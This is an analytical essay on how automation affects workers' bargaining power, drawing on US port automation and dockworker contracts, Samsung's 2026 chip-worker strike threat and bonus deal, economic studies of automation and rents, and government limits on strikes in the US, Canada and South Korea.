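There is little evidence that automated terminals move cargo faster. In 2021, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than others (Hansa, 2021). In GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Automated cranes can work poorly in fog or rain, and people have to step in when something unexpected happens.

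West Coast employers say in the Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* that modern terminals are about 50 per cent more efficient. They measure efficiency as cargo moved per hour of labour, which can rise even if ships wait longer. Suppose a conventional crane with one driver moves 30 containers an hour, and one person supervises four automated cranes that each move 24. The automated cranes move 96 containers per hour of labour, more than three times as many, but unloading a ship with the same number of cranes takes 25 per cent longer.

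The evidence on jobs is just as divided. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study that found paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. The Economic Roundtable, a research group the ILWU had commissioned, concluded that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of about 13,000 jobs (roughly 600), according to SupplyChainBrain.

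Both findings could be correct. An automated terminal may need fewer people per container but take so much cargo from its neighbours that its own workforce grows. The starting date also matters, because hours rise quickly when a terminal reopens after a closure. One US operator told the GAO that it had spent ten years rebuilding its terminals and had to close for part of that time. It doubled its capacity and employed fewer dockworkers and more skilled technicians, and its total labour costs rose, partly because it had expanded. Another operator automated a new site on empty land and added hundreds of jobs.

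The GAO found too little research to draw broad conclusions. Most likely, automation reduces the labour needed per container, and growth in trade determines whether total employment falls. The Congressional Research Service (2025) similarly notes that changes in trade may affect jobs more than automation does.

Operators told the GAO that automated cargo equipment may take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself. Some buy it anyway because it stacks containers more densely or runs on electricity. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*, early adopters had also underestimated several benefits, including the "effective elimination of labor-related disruptions". A machine that works more slowly than a crew may still be worth buying if the crew can shut the terminal by striking.

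### Richer dockworkers, fewer per container

The West Coast dockworkers' union has prospered even as employers have needed fewer of its members for each container. The Pacific Maritime Association reports that fully registered longshore workers who were paid for at least 2,000 hours in 2025 earned an average of $236,271. That year, 15,759 registered workers, slightly fewer than in 1960, handled 16.8 million loaded container units. In 1960 the ports moved less than half a million tons of container cargo.

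Employers say the workforce has grown by 50 per cent since 2002, which implies that it had fallen to around 10,500, about a third below the 1960 figure. It recovered as trade with Asia grew. On the East and Gulf coasts, hours worked rose by 43 per cent between 2014 and 2024, slightly faster than tonnage, so the cargo handled per hour did not increase.

So dock unions have not been shrinking steadily, at least in recent decades. But dock employment holds up only if trade grows at least as fast as cargo per worker. If trade grows by 3 per cent a year and cargo per worker by 2 per cent, employment rises by about 1 per cent a year. If trade then stops growing, employment falls by about 2 per cent a year and halves in about 34 years. If trade stayed flat and better automation raised cargo per worker by 10 per cent a year, employment would halve in a little over seven years.

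When fewer workers are needed per container, each worker can have more power for a time. In 2025, West Coast ports handled more than 1,000 loaded container units per registered worker, so a walkout by a small group could hold up a lot of cargo. But employers there paid about $250 in wages and benefits per loaded unit, which gives them a strong incentive to automate, and a smaller workforce is also easier to replace in a strike.

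### Why dockworkers kept power longer than miners

Power stations could burn oil when miners went on strike, but importers have no good substitute for dockworkers. Air freight is far too expensive for most of what ships carry. Port traffic also grew for decades, so employers could share some of the gains with dockworkers and still earn more themselves. British coal was losing customers well before 1984, which left the pits' owner with much less to share.

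The ILA also avoided the split that ruined the miners' strike. Its contract covers the whole coast from Maine to Texas, so no large group of members kept working at a rival container port there. British registered dockers lacked this advantage because ships could go to Felixstowe instead.

American dockworkers have less leverage because a different union represents each coast. The ILWU's contract on the West Coast runs until 2028 and the ILA's on the East Coast until 2030, so shippers facing a strike on one coast can send some of their cargo to the other. The share of Asian imports that comes through Los Angeles and Long Beach has fallen from about 55 per cent in the early 2000s to less than 40 per cent. Labour disputes are only one possible reason, but the shift shows that importers can switch ports if they have time.

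Automation also threatened dockworkers more slowly than oil-fired power stations replaced coal. The government could switch on idle stations within weeks, but a port has to rebuild its yard to automate, often while still handling ships. A few operators told the GAO that an automated terminal needs a very large volume of cargo to recover its cost.

### Whether the bargains bought time

The 1960 agreement did little to delay containers, since its purpose was to let employers use new methods. It made employers pay for the change and gave members a safe way to retire. The ban in the 2024 contract, by contrast, is meant to delay automation, and it may do so for longer than the contract's six years. A terminal operator who needs 10 to 20 years to recover the cost of a machine has little reason to order one without knowing whether the next contract will permit it.

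It is harder to judge how much unions have delayed automation so far. The GAO compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones in 2023. Nine of the foreign ports and four of the American ones had automated yard cranes. Six of the foreign ports used remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships, but none of the American ports did. Operators named labour agreements as one cause, but also pointed out that the foreign ports handle more cargo and move more of it directly between ships, which is easier to automate.

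Dockworkers must bargain again for any delay to automation each time a contract ends, but employers who win a right to automate may keep it permanently. The ILWU let employers build automated terminals from 2008 in return for better benefits, and that right is still in its contract. In its latest negotiations, the union had less success offsetting that concession than it had on pay, according to S&P Global. It did win rules on how many mechanics must work at automated terminals.

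Those mechanics could become the dockworkers' last source of leverage. Both unions have won the right to maintain the equipment that replaces their members, and operators told the GAO that automated machines tend to break down more often than conventional ones. A terminal without crane drivers would still stop if nobody repaired its cranes. But it would need far fewer mechanics than it once needed drivers, and the manufacturer's technicians might be able to do the work if the contract allowed it.

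## How chip workers' gains give employers a reason to automate

In a modern chip plant, machines already process the chips and carry them from one step to the next, and most of the staff keep the machines working. In May 2026, such workers threatened an 18-day strike at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Some of them won bonuses worth more than $400,000 each. Samsung had by then been planning for more than two years to run its plants without people.

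### What people still do in a chip plant

Chips begin as wafers, discs of silicon that go through hundreds of processing steps over several months. Automated systems move the wafers around the plant in sealed pods, so workers rarely handle them. People maintain the equipment, watch for readings that drift and decide what to do when something goes wrong. Technicians from the equipment makers also visit to repair machines too sensitive to send away.

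If most of the staff strike, the plant slows gradually. An engineer quoted in *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026), a news article from the market research firm TrendForce, warned that machines would stop working over time and hold up the rest of the line. Suppose one step needs all ten of its machines, and three break down with nobody free to repair them. The whole line then slows to 70 per cent of its normal speed, even if every other machine works. In a small strike, the remaining staff can do the urgent repairs, so output may not fall at all.

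An abrupt stop does more damage because it upsets the temperature and pressure inside the machines and can ruin the wafers in them. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) puts the cost of each wafer at about $20,000. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026) reports that Samsung began a "warm-down" a week before the planned strike. It fed fewer new wafers into its lines, prioritized its most valuable products and removed about 15,000 wafer pods from the transport system at one site.

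Restarting and stabilising the lines could take another two to three weeks. An 18-day strike might therefore disrupt production for 32 to 39 days, although the strikers would lose only 18 days' pay. Because of the warm-down, the threat of a strike also reduced Samsung's output before any worker had lost a day's pay.

### From 5,000 strikers to 48,000

Samsung's workers had tried a long strike before, in July 2024, when a union with more than 28,000 members called a three-day walkout and then extended it indefinitely. Only about 5,000 people took part. The union said the strike had disrupted production, but TrendForce concluded in *Samsung’s Labor Union Intends to Launch Indefinite Strike* (2024) that it had not, because automated chip plants need few workers. TrendForce expected little effect even if the strike continued.

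A different union led the dispute in 2026. Its membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*. That was more than half of the 128,881 people Samsung employed at the end of 2025, and the first time a single union had represented a majority of them.

The union held a rally on 23 April, and many workers missed the night shift that followed. The number of wafers moving between steps fell by 58.1 per cent in Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, and by 74.3 per cent on one foundry line. It fell by only 18.4 per cent in memory, where Samsung was making its record profits. These figures come from a Korean news report and cover a single night. They measure activity inside the plant, some of which Samsung could make up later, so the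 loss of finished chips was probably smaller.

The union then planned for about 48,000 people to strike from 21 May to 7 June. Estimates of the cost differed more than a hundredfold. TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) cites observers who thought a 5 per cent slowdown in memory production would cost less than 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in quarterly revenue. The union predicted losses of about 1 trillion won a day, and one news report put the cost of a complete shutdown at up to 100 trillion.

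Both ends of this range are doubtful. The lowest assumes quarterly sales of around 23 trillion won, but Samsung's operating profit for 2026 was forecast at around 300 trillion, or 75 trillion a quarter, and sales must be higher than profit. The highest assumes a complete shutdown, which was very unlikely because safety law restricts strikes in plants with toxic gases and chemicals. A JPMorgan analyst expected 18 days of reduced production to cost a little over 4 trillion won in revenue.

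Samsung also sought an injunction, and a judge in Suwon granted part of the request, according to 许 in *釜底抽薪！对工会妥协奖金之后，三星押注2030年实现AI无人工厂*. The order treated chip production as a protected safety facility and barred a strike from affecting output, with a fine of about 100 million won ($67,000) for each day of violation. Over 18 days, the fines would have totaled about $25 for each striker, so they alone could hardly have deterred the strike. The order mattered more if it required enough people to stay at work to keep the lines running. But it did not forbid the strike itself, which some governments can do, and an official quoted by TrendForce expected losses of 10 to 20 trillion won even if a court banned illegal strike action.

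### The May agreement

The two sides reached a deal on 20 May, the day before the strike was due to begin, after South Korea's labour minister joined the talks in person. The union had modelled its demands on an agreement at SK Hynix, the other big South Korean maker of memory chips.

| | Share of operating profit for bonuses | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix's agreement, September 2025 | 10% | 10 years |
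| Samsung union's demand | 15% | Permanent |
| Samsung's offer before the deal | About 13% | 2026 only |
| Final deal at Samsung | 10.5% of the chip division's profit | 10 years, if profit is high enough |

The 10.5 per cent comes on top of a cash bonus of up to half a chip worker's annual salary. Quartz reports that Samsung will pay the 10.5 per cent in shares, with a third available at once, a third after one year and a third after two. Workers get no shares for any year in which the chip division's operating profit misses a threshold of 200 trillion won from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035.

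A union source quoted in *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern* (Shim and Yang, 2026) said a memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won (about $53,000) could expect bonuses of around 626 million won ($416,000) for 2026. An 18-day strike would have cost that worker about 4 million won in basic pay, less than 1 per cent of the bonus, so Samsung could not have expected such workers to end a strike for lack of money.

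The union accepted a smaller share of profit than Samsung had offered for 2026 in return for a much longer commitment. If both percentages applied to a profit of 300 trillion won, the offer would have meant a one-time payout of 39 trillion won. The deal would provide 31.5 trillion for 2026 and at least 21 trillion for 2027 if the chip division reached its threshold, so its total would exceed the offer in the second year.

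### Why 2026 was different

The larger turnout best explains why a strike could now threaten production. Samsung's plants were presumably at least as automated in 2026 as in 2024, but managers and non-strikers could not cover for 48,000 people as they could for 5,000.

SK Hynix's bonuses probably explain the turnout. Samsung paid no performance bonuses in 2024, when its chip business was recovering from heavy losses. In February 2026 SK Hynix paid bonuses averaging about $95,000, and profit forecasts suggested the next ones would exceed $460,000. Samsung's workers could see what a similar employer was willing to pay for similar work, and their union grew twelvefold in the seven months after SK Hynix made its deal.

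SK Hynix also gave some of Samsung's chip workers a better outside option. The union's leader said that about 200 Samsung employees had moved there in four months. SK Hynix has only 35,000 staff and could never hire most of them. But Samsung was trying to catch up with SK Hynix in high-bandwidth memory, which AI systems need, and losing experienced engineers would make that harder.

There was so much money to share because memory was scarce. Demand from AI data centres had helped push DRAM prices up more than tenfold in a year. When Samsung asked Apple to pay twice as much for memory, as a negotiating tactic, Apple reportedly agreed at once. Higher prices raise S in Nash's formula, which is the total sum available if the company and its workers agree.

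Scarcity could have reduced the damage a strike would do to Samsung, because higher prices could make up for lost output. Analysts expected the strike to remove 3 to 4 per cent of the world's DRAM supply. If they meant a quarter's supply, that is about half a week of demand, and the world had four to six weeks of stock. Buyers would probably have bid up prices long before they ran out. If Samsung had lost 10 per cent of its output for the quarter and prices had risen by 20 per cent, its revenue from memory not already sold at a fixed price would have risen by 8 per cent.

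Samsung had more to fear from losing customers to SK Hynix or the American company Micron. Testing and approving another supplier's chips is slow and expensive, so customers who switched might not return for years. Apple and HP had already asked Samsung how the strike would affect them. But memory was scarce everywhere, so Samsung's rivals probably had little to spare for new customers.

The strike threat is unlikely to account for the whole bonus. At 31.5 trillion won, the pool for 2026 would be about eight times the revenue that JPMorgan's analyst expected Samsung to lose from a strike. Samsung may have feared a worse strike, or a series of them, but it also had to stop its engineers leaving. The final share of profit is very close to SK Hynix's 10 per cent. The threat therefore seems to have helped Samsung's workers roughly match SK Hynix's pay and turn a one-off payment into a ten-year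 commitment.

### How the bonuses split the union

Union members approved the deal on 27 May with 73.7 per cent of the vote, but support was 21.1 per cent in the National Samsung Electronics Union, a smaller union whose 7,283 members mostly worked outside the chip business. The new bonuses were for the chip division, and *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that some chip workers would receive up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff. A third union, with many members in consumer electronics, said it would sue because it could not vote.

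Members began leaving the largest union faster after it made the deal. By 4 June it had 58,270 members, fewer than the 64,440 it needed for a majority (김, 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*). At the end of June it had 54,165, or 42 per cent of the workforce (김, 2026, *삼성 초기업노조 최승호 재신임...'분리교섭·메가프로젝트 개입' 힘 받을 듯*). Its leader won a confidence vote that month with 87.5 per cent support, so the members who stayed were mostly satisfied.

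Many of those who left seem to have joined another union. The National Samsung Electronics Union and the third union each grew to more than 20,000 members by early June. The number of organised workers at Samsung may not have fallen, but no single union could now speak for most of them. This weakened chip workers' associational power, though they kept their structural power.

Nottinghamshire's miners weakened the 1984 strike by continuing to work. Samsung's union stayed united until it won a deal, which then split its members because a few divisions received most of the gain. *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September the union was trying to repair some of the damage by winning over staff in the non-memory chip divisions, including the foundry, where absences had affected output most in April.

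### Plants without people by 2030

Samsung was planning unmanned plants before the dispute. In 2023 the company said it had begun building unmanned lines for packaging, the stage at which finished chips get their protective cases and electrical connections. The lines made up about 20 per cent of its packaging capacity and needed 85 per cent fewer manufacturing staff, according to Tsai and Lin in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency*. Samsung aimed to convert the rest by 2030.

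Basheer (2024), in *Samsung is Setting Up a No-Human, All-AI Chip Factory*, reported that by January 2024 Samsung had extended its 2030 target for running without human workers to the plants that make the chips. The plan relies partly on small sensors that show whether plasma, the electrically charged gas used to etch patterns, evenly covers a wafer. Shilov, in *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, describes these sensors as a first step towards a system that adjusts the machines without human help. Samsung therefore had this target six months before the 2024 strike and more than two years before the bonus deal.

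The dispute could still have made the plan more urgent. In June 2026 Samsung launched a platform that shares live production data with about 60 partners, mainly equipment makers, and feeds it into an AI system for running Samsung's plants. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) presents the platform as a response to the union, as does the headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). Neither article cites a statement from Samsung to support this. The launch came only three weeks after the union's vote, so most of the work on the platform must have started before the vote.

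Whatever its purpose, the platform could weaken a future strike. Equipment makers can use the data to diagnose faults remotely, and might do so while Samsung's own engineers were on strike. Samsung would then depend more on its suppliers' technicians, who may also be able to halt production by refusing to work.

People still run Samsung's "unmanned" packaging lines. The company moved operators from the lines to a control centre, where they manage the equipment and look for faults. Each of these operators matters more to production than before, as do the controllers of driverless mine trucks, but a smaller group is also easier to replace in a strike.

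The bonus deal gives Samsung less reason to cut jobs than its cost suggests. The pool is a share of profit, so cutting jobs does not shrink it. Suppose 50,000 workers share a pool of 30 trillion won and get 600 million won each. If machines replace half of them, the rest get 1.2 billion won each, and Samsung saves only salaries and ordinary bonuses. American dockworkers' container royalties work much the same way.

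The power Samsung's workers could use in the next negotiation gives the company a stronger reason to automate. The current agreement runs until 2035. If Samsung met its 2030 target, far fewer workers would be able to stop production when it negotiated the next agreement. It would also have less to fear from strikes over other issues, such as basic pay, before 2035.

### Why automation removes well-paid jobs

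Employers have a more general reason to automate jobs that pay rents. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model an economy where these rents come from bargaining, efficiency wages, licensing or custom. When a new machine could do many jobs equally well, firms save the most by using it in the jobs that pay the highest rents. The displaced workers then move to jobs with lower rents or none, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call rent dissipation.

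Automating a job can be profitable for a firm and wasteful for the economy. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by using the machine, but the worker loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $24 an hour and frees up labour worth only $20 elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much automation had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries, using data on robots, software and specialised machinery. They then worked out how many tasks each group had lost, based on who did the routine jobs in those industries in 1980.

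Between 1980 and 2016, groups of workers that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks saw their average pay fall by nearly a fifth relative to other groups. Most of this decline was a fall in what members of the group could earn in any job. But pay fell further for a group's well-paid members, especially those between the 70th and 95th percentiles, than for its low-paid ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret this extra loss, about a fifth of the total, as lost rents. On this interpretation, the jobs that disappeared had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' next best option.

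Some of that premium might have compensated people for unpleasant or dangerous work. After adjusting for survey data on job quality, Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a premium of 28 per cent, compared with 37 per cent without the adjustment. They also found that groups exposed to automation had moved out of industries and occupations with signs of high rents, such as low quit rates.

They attribute 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. Automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. These estimates depend on a detailed model and are less certain than the pattern of wage losses.

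The results support the idea that workers who win a rent make their jobs more attractive to automate, even if they never strike. The data cannot separate bargained rents from other kinds, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo also note that the waste disappears if firms and workers bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay. A profit share like Samsung's is closer to such a bargain than a high hourly wage is, because the company cannot reduce the pool by replacing one more worker.

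### When the money is already in the plant

Chipmakers are also exposed because they spend so much before production starts. Samsung planned to spend $73 billion on chip plants, equipment and research in 2026 alone. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, models a firm that builds its plant first and bargains with its workers afterwards. If a fraction s of the investment would be lost without production, the workers receive

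w = β × [R − (1 − s) × K]

where R is revenue, K is the cost of the plant and β is the workers' bargaining strength, as in Nash's formula.

Suppose R is $100 million, K is $60 million and β is one half. If the firm could recover the plant's full cost, s would be 0 and the workers would get $20 million, half of what remained after paying for the plant. If the plant were worthless for any other purpose, s would be 1 and the workers would get $50 million. The firm would then have only $50 million to cover a cost of $60 million, an example of what economists call a holdup problem.

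A firm that foresees the problem can avoid bargaining with workers by using machines instead, if machines can do the work. If machines cannot, Presidente's model predicts that the firm will invest less. Strong unions could therefore lead to more robots in industries that can automate and fewer new plants in industries that cannot.

Presidente compared yearly robot purchases in 18 industries across 35 rich and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015. He used the market for second-hand equipment to judge how much of their investment firms could recover, since equipment that is useful elsewhere is easier to resell. Investment was hardest to recover in carmaking and chemicals and easiest in construction.

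In industries where irrecoverable investment was one standard deviation above average, three measures of workers' institutional strength were each associated with about 0.2 to 0.4 additional robots per 1,000 workers a year. The measures were constitutional labour rights, employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements. Only the link with employee representation was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, while the other two met a weaker threshold. Union membership showed no significant link in this comparison.

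The effect also looks small beside the differences between countries. In 2013 carmakers had about 100 robots per 1,000 workers in France, Japan and South Korea, but 5 in Ireland. Japan's electronics industry used almost 80 per 1,000, as many as South Korea's and more than five times as many as in other rich countries. Yet union agreements covered well under a fifth of Japanese workers. Employers have strong reasons to buy robots besides escaping unions. Presidente accepts that his evidence does not establish cause and effect.

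### Do strikes speed up automation?

England's Industrial Revolution provides some of the most direct evidence on strikes. In *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, Aurich and Dittmar (2023) found that more strikes went with significantly more patents. The link was strongest in textiles, the most dynamic industry, and remained after they accounted for each industry's wages and output.

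Workers in England could organise more freely after unions became legal in 1824. Aurich and Dittmar find that this changed how inventors responded to strikes and what kinds of technology they developed, which makes it harder to dismiss the link between strikes and invention as a coincidence of boom years that brought both. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and patents don't show which machines employers bought or how many workers those machines replaced.

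Modern European evidence is less clear. *The robots strike back* (2026) covers 14 countries from 1992 to 2017 and finds no conclusive evidence that strikes alone predict the spread of robots. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries with lightly regulated labour relations, but with slower automation where relations were more regulated and cooperative.

A strike may make employers in both kinds of country equally keen to automate, but they are not equally free to do so. It may strengthen the case for buying machines where employers can introduce them freely, but where employers have to consult or bargain first, workers can use a strike to win delays or conditions, as American dockworkers did in 2024. This explanation also fits Presidente's results, since countries with strong labour institutions could have more robots overall even if individual strikes slowed their adoption.

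Cooperation can also protect workers after a plant adopts robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) links German employment records to data on which plants adopted robots. Existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs when a plant had a works council, a body elected to represent employees. The paper argues that workers become more valuable to a firm when labour is scarce and replacing them is expensive. Presidente cites another German study, which found that robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members.

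The German results cover what happens to workers after a firm buys robots, so they do not show that works councils discourage firms from buying them. Works councils can help existing employees keep their jobs, much as the dockworkers' 1960 guarantee did, while fewer jobs remain for future employees.

### What robots do to unions

Automation can weaken unions even when employers do not choose it for that purpose. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) uses new data on union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. In regions more exposed to industrial robots, the share of workers in unions fell, mainly because jobs moved away from industries where unions had traditionally been strong. IZA World of Labor's summary of the research, *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, notes that workers are still interested in collective action.

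A factory worker who moves to a warehouse or a restaurant may want a union as much as before but find none to join. Displaced chip workers could face the same problem because Samsung's unions are organised around one company. A worker who left for a different industry would have to organise again with new colleagues, probably from a weaker position.

This effect also makes the statistics harder to interpret. If strong unions encourage employers to buy robots, and robots then reduce union membership, the two effects can partly cancel out in comparisons of robots and membership from the same years. Presidente found that countries with higher union membership in 1994 added more robots per worker over the next two decades. When he compared industries using each year's membership, he found no significant link. Falling membership may be one reason for the difference, though the simpler comparison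 of countries leaves more room for other explanations.

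## When governments forbid strikes or require human workers

Governments have the strongest reason to stop the strikes that do the most damage. A closed port or railway hurts importers, factories and shoppers who have no part in the negotiations, so they press politicians to end the strike. But governments can also add to workers' leverage by making it illegal to run a train or refuse an insurance claim without a qualified person. So workers at a bottleneck can lose leverage while employers still need them, or keep some after a machine could do their job.

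### How a strike ban changes the settlement

Emergency strike laws usually apply when a strike threatens to harm outsiders. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a US president can ask a court to halt a stoppage that would endanger national health or safety. South Korea's labour minister can halt one that threatens serious harm to the national economy. Canada's government used section 107 of its labour code in nine disputes in 2024 and 2025, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). All nine involved airlines, railways, ports, a courier firm or the post office. This is partly because Canadian federal labour law mostly covers transport, banking and telecommunications, but none of the disputes involved a bank or phone company.

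How a strike ban affects pay depends on what replaces the strike. In the earlier example of a factory with 1,000 technicians and no stock, the threat of a 30-day strike brought each technician $16,500 for the month. Suppose the government would end any strike after five days and let an arbitrator set pay for the other 25 days. If the technicians and the factory expect an award of $9,000 a month per technician, Nash's formula gives a settlement of $10,250 each. If they expect $16,500, the technicians still get $16,500. Their pay now depends mostly on the arbitrator and much less on the damage they can do by striking.

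Arbitrators often look at what similar workers have won elsewhere. This practice protects workers only while some comparable group can still strike. A strike ban also gives employers less reason to make a good offer, as the union lawyer Paul Cavalluzzo argues in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal change in right to strike splits labour bar* (2026).

### Workers who went back

On 29 September 2002, employers locked out 10,500 dockworkers at 29 US West Coast ports, accusing them of working slowly. FleetOwner's *Labor troubles ahead* (2002) cites estimates that the shutdown cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day, though such figures often include trade that is only delayed. President George W. Bush obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act on 8 October, and the ports reopened the next day. A judge then banned strikes and lockouts for 80 days, according to the Sailors' Union of the Pacific.

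The main dispute was about technology. A board of inquiry found that both sides expected to agree on pay and pensions once they had settled technology and arbitration (The American Presidency Project). The two sides announced a contract on 24 November, a month before the ban would have expired (Capital Research Center, 2003). The contract let employers introduce scanners and tracking systems that would eliminate about 400 clerks' jobs. In return, existing clerks got guaranteed work and members got larger pensions, much as in 1960.

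In 2022 Congress stopped American rail workers from striking. About 115,000 of them were negotiating with the big freight railways, and members of four of the 12 unions had voted down a tentative deal. Congress imposed the deal on all 12 unions a week before a strike could have begun on 9 December. The workers got a 24 per cent pay rise over five years and one extra day of personal leave. Senators voted 52 to 43 to add seven days of paid sick leave, but the measure needed 60 votes. By mid-2023 more than half of the union members at the largest railways had won some sick leave in separate talks, so the imposed contract delayed that gain for many of them but did not end their bargaining.

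South Korea's emergency adjustment power bans a strike for 30 days while the state labour commission tries to mediate. If mediation fails, the commission can impose terms. Governments have used the power only four times since 1963, most recently against airline pilots in 2005 (Financial News, *Estimated losses of up to 100 trillion won*, 2026). The government invoked it when Asiana's pilots had been on strike for 25 days (XFNews, *SKorea's Asiana Airlines pilots end strike as govt invokes emergency powers*) and when Korean Air's pilots were on the fourth day of their strike (AP, *South Korea intervenes to end pilot strike*, 2005).

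Accounts differ on how those disputes ended. Financial News reports that all four emergency cases ended in voluntary settlements, but Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority* reports that the commission imposed terms on the pilots. The second account is more likely to be correct about Asiana, because Aviation Week's *Other News* (2005) reported at the time that talks had failed and the case had gone to the commission. If so, after almost four weeks without pay, Asiana's pilots received terms set by the commission.

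South Korea has since adopted a milder limit on such strikes. In 2008 it replaced compulsory arbitration of disputes in essential services with a required minimum level of service, according to the National Labor Relations Commission's *Labor Relations Commission in Korea*. The four-day strike in 2005 had forced Korean Air to cancel more than 1,000 flights. When about 180 of its pilots planned a ten-day strike in 2016, the airline cancelled 148 flights, according to Park's *Korean Air pilots go on strike today* (2016). The newer rules still allowed the pilots to strike but greatly reduced the damage they could do.

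### Workers who defied the order

About 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981 for higher pay and a shorter week, although the law forbids federal employees to strike. They had earlier voted down an offer worth about $40 million. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 who did not. The strikers gained nothing. Their union lost its right to represent controllers that October, and most of the strikers could not return to the job until President Bill Clinton lifted the ban on rehiring them in 1993.

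The government had prepared for this strike, as the British government had for the miners' strike. It used supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and military staff, and it cut the number of flights to what they could handle. About half of normal flights ran at first, and most returned within weeks. Training replacements took years. The controllers' work was still essential, but the government could manage with less of it until the replacements were trained.

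Air Canada's flight attendants had a better result in August 2025. They walked out on the 16th, and within hours the jobs minister used section 107 to order them back to work and send the dispute to arbitration. iNFOnews' *After Air Canada strike, Section 107 of labour code is ‘dead’* reports that they ignored the order. Three days later they reached a deal with the airline that included pay for some of the work they do before take-off, one of their main demands.

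In Labour Views Nova Scotia's *Parliament’s Back. Your Right to Strike May Not Be* (2026), the union columnist Danny Cavanagh calls this workers' only win in a decade. The win was partial. Members rejected the wage offer in the deal, and the union had agreed to binding arbitration. The arbitrator then ruled largely for the airline, according to *Air Canada secures favourable arbitration outcome in national flight attendant wage dispute* (2026) by Fasken, a law firm that counts the airline as a client.

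An order to return to work is therefore strongest against replaceable workers. The Canadian government did not employ the flight attendants, so it could not dismiss them, and safety rules prevented the airline from carrying passengers without trained cabin crew. Coal miners were also hard to replace in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter used the Taft-Hartley Act against a national strike and, according to PBS (2002), failed. If AI systems could take over the work within hours, workers who defied an order would be closer to the position of the air traffic controllers.

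### New limits in Canada and South Korea

Canadian governments had long used section 107 for narrower purposes. From the summer of 2024, ministers treated it as a power to override the right to strike by emailing the labour board, according to the law professor David Doorey (2025). HillNotes' *Constitutional Protection of the Right to Strike* (2025) reports that the board has held that it cannot refuse such an instruction.

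Bill C-39, which would rewrite the minister's power to end work stoppages, passed the House of Commons by 169 votes to 153 on 3 December 2026 (Powless, 2026, *CP NewsAlert*). It still has to pass the Senate. The minister would have to appoint a mediator by day 75 of a 90-day conciliation period, and the mediator would have up to 21 days to find a deal. A public report would follow five days later. The minister could end a stoppage only after it had begun, and only if the minister found that it would have a "significant adverse national impact".

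Employers complain that they could no longer get an order before a strike starts. But the mediator's report could be public by about day 101, so a minister could be ready to act almost as soon as workers walked out. Tom Doran, who leads the dockworkers' union in Canada, says every port dispute affects the economy, so the test effectively abolishes the right to strike at ports. He is probably right that port disputes will often meet the test, although a minister might still choose not to act.

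Canadian courts may limit governments' power to forbid strikes. In February 2026 Ontario's Court of Appeal ruled that laws ordering strikers back to work breach a constitutional right but can be justified if they provide neutral arbitration, according to HRD's *Ontario court establishes new constitutional framework for back-to-work legislation*. The ruling concerned legislation, and unions have separately challenged the ministerial orders under section 107.

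On 17 May 2026, three days before Samsung's workers won their bonus deal, South Korea's prime minister threatened them with emergency adjustment, which bans strikes for 30 days. In September the government issued guidance that limits lawful strikes over issues including bonuses, AI and factory moves (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*). Both unions and employers criticised it (Jung, 2026, *New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides*). Such limits could matter more than a 30-day ban, because workers who may strike over pay but not over automation can win raises while their employer installs the machines that will end their leverage.

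### May an employer automate strikers' jobs?

No US court has squarely decided whether employers may permanently replace strikers with machines, according to Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student. The Supreme Court held in 1938, in a case about the telegraph company Mackay Radio, that employers may hire permanent human replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. They may not permanently replace workers who strike against an employer's illegal conduct.

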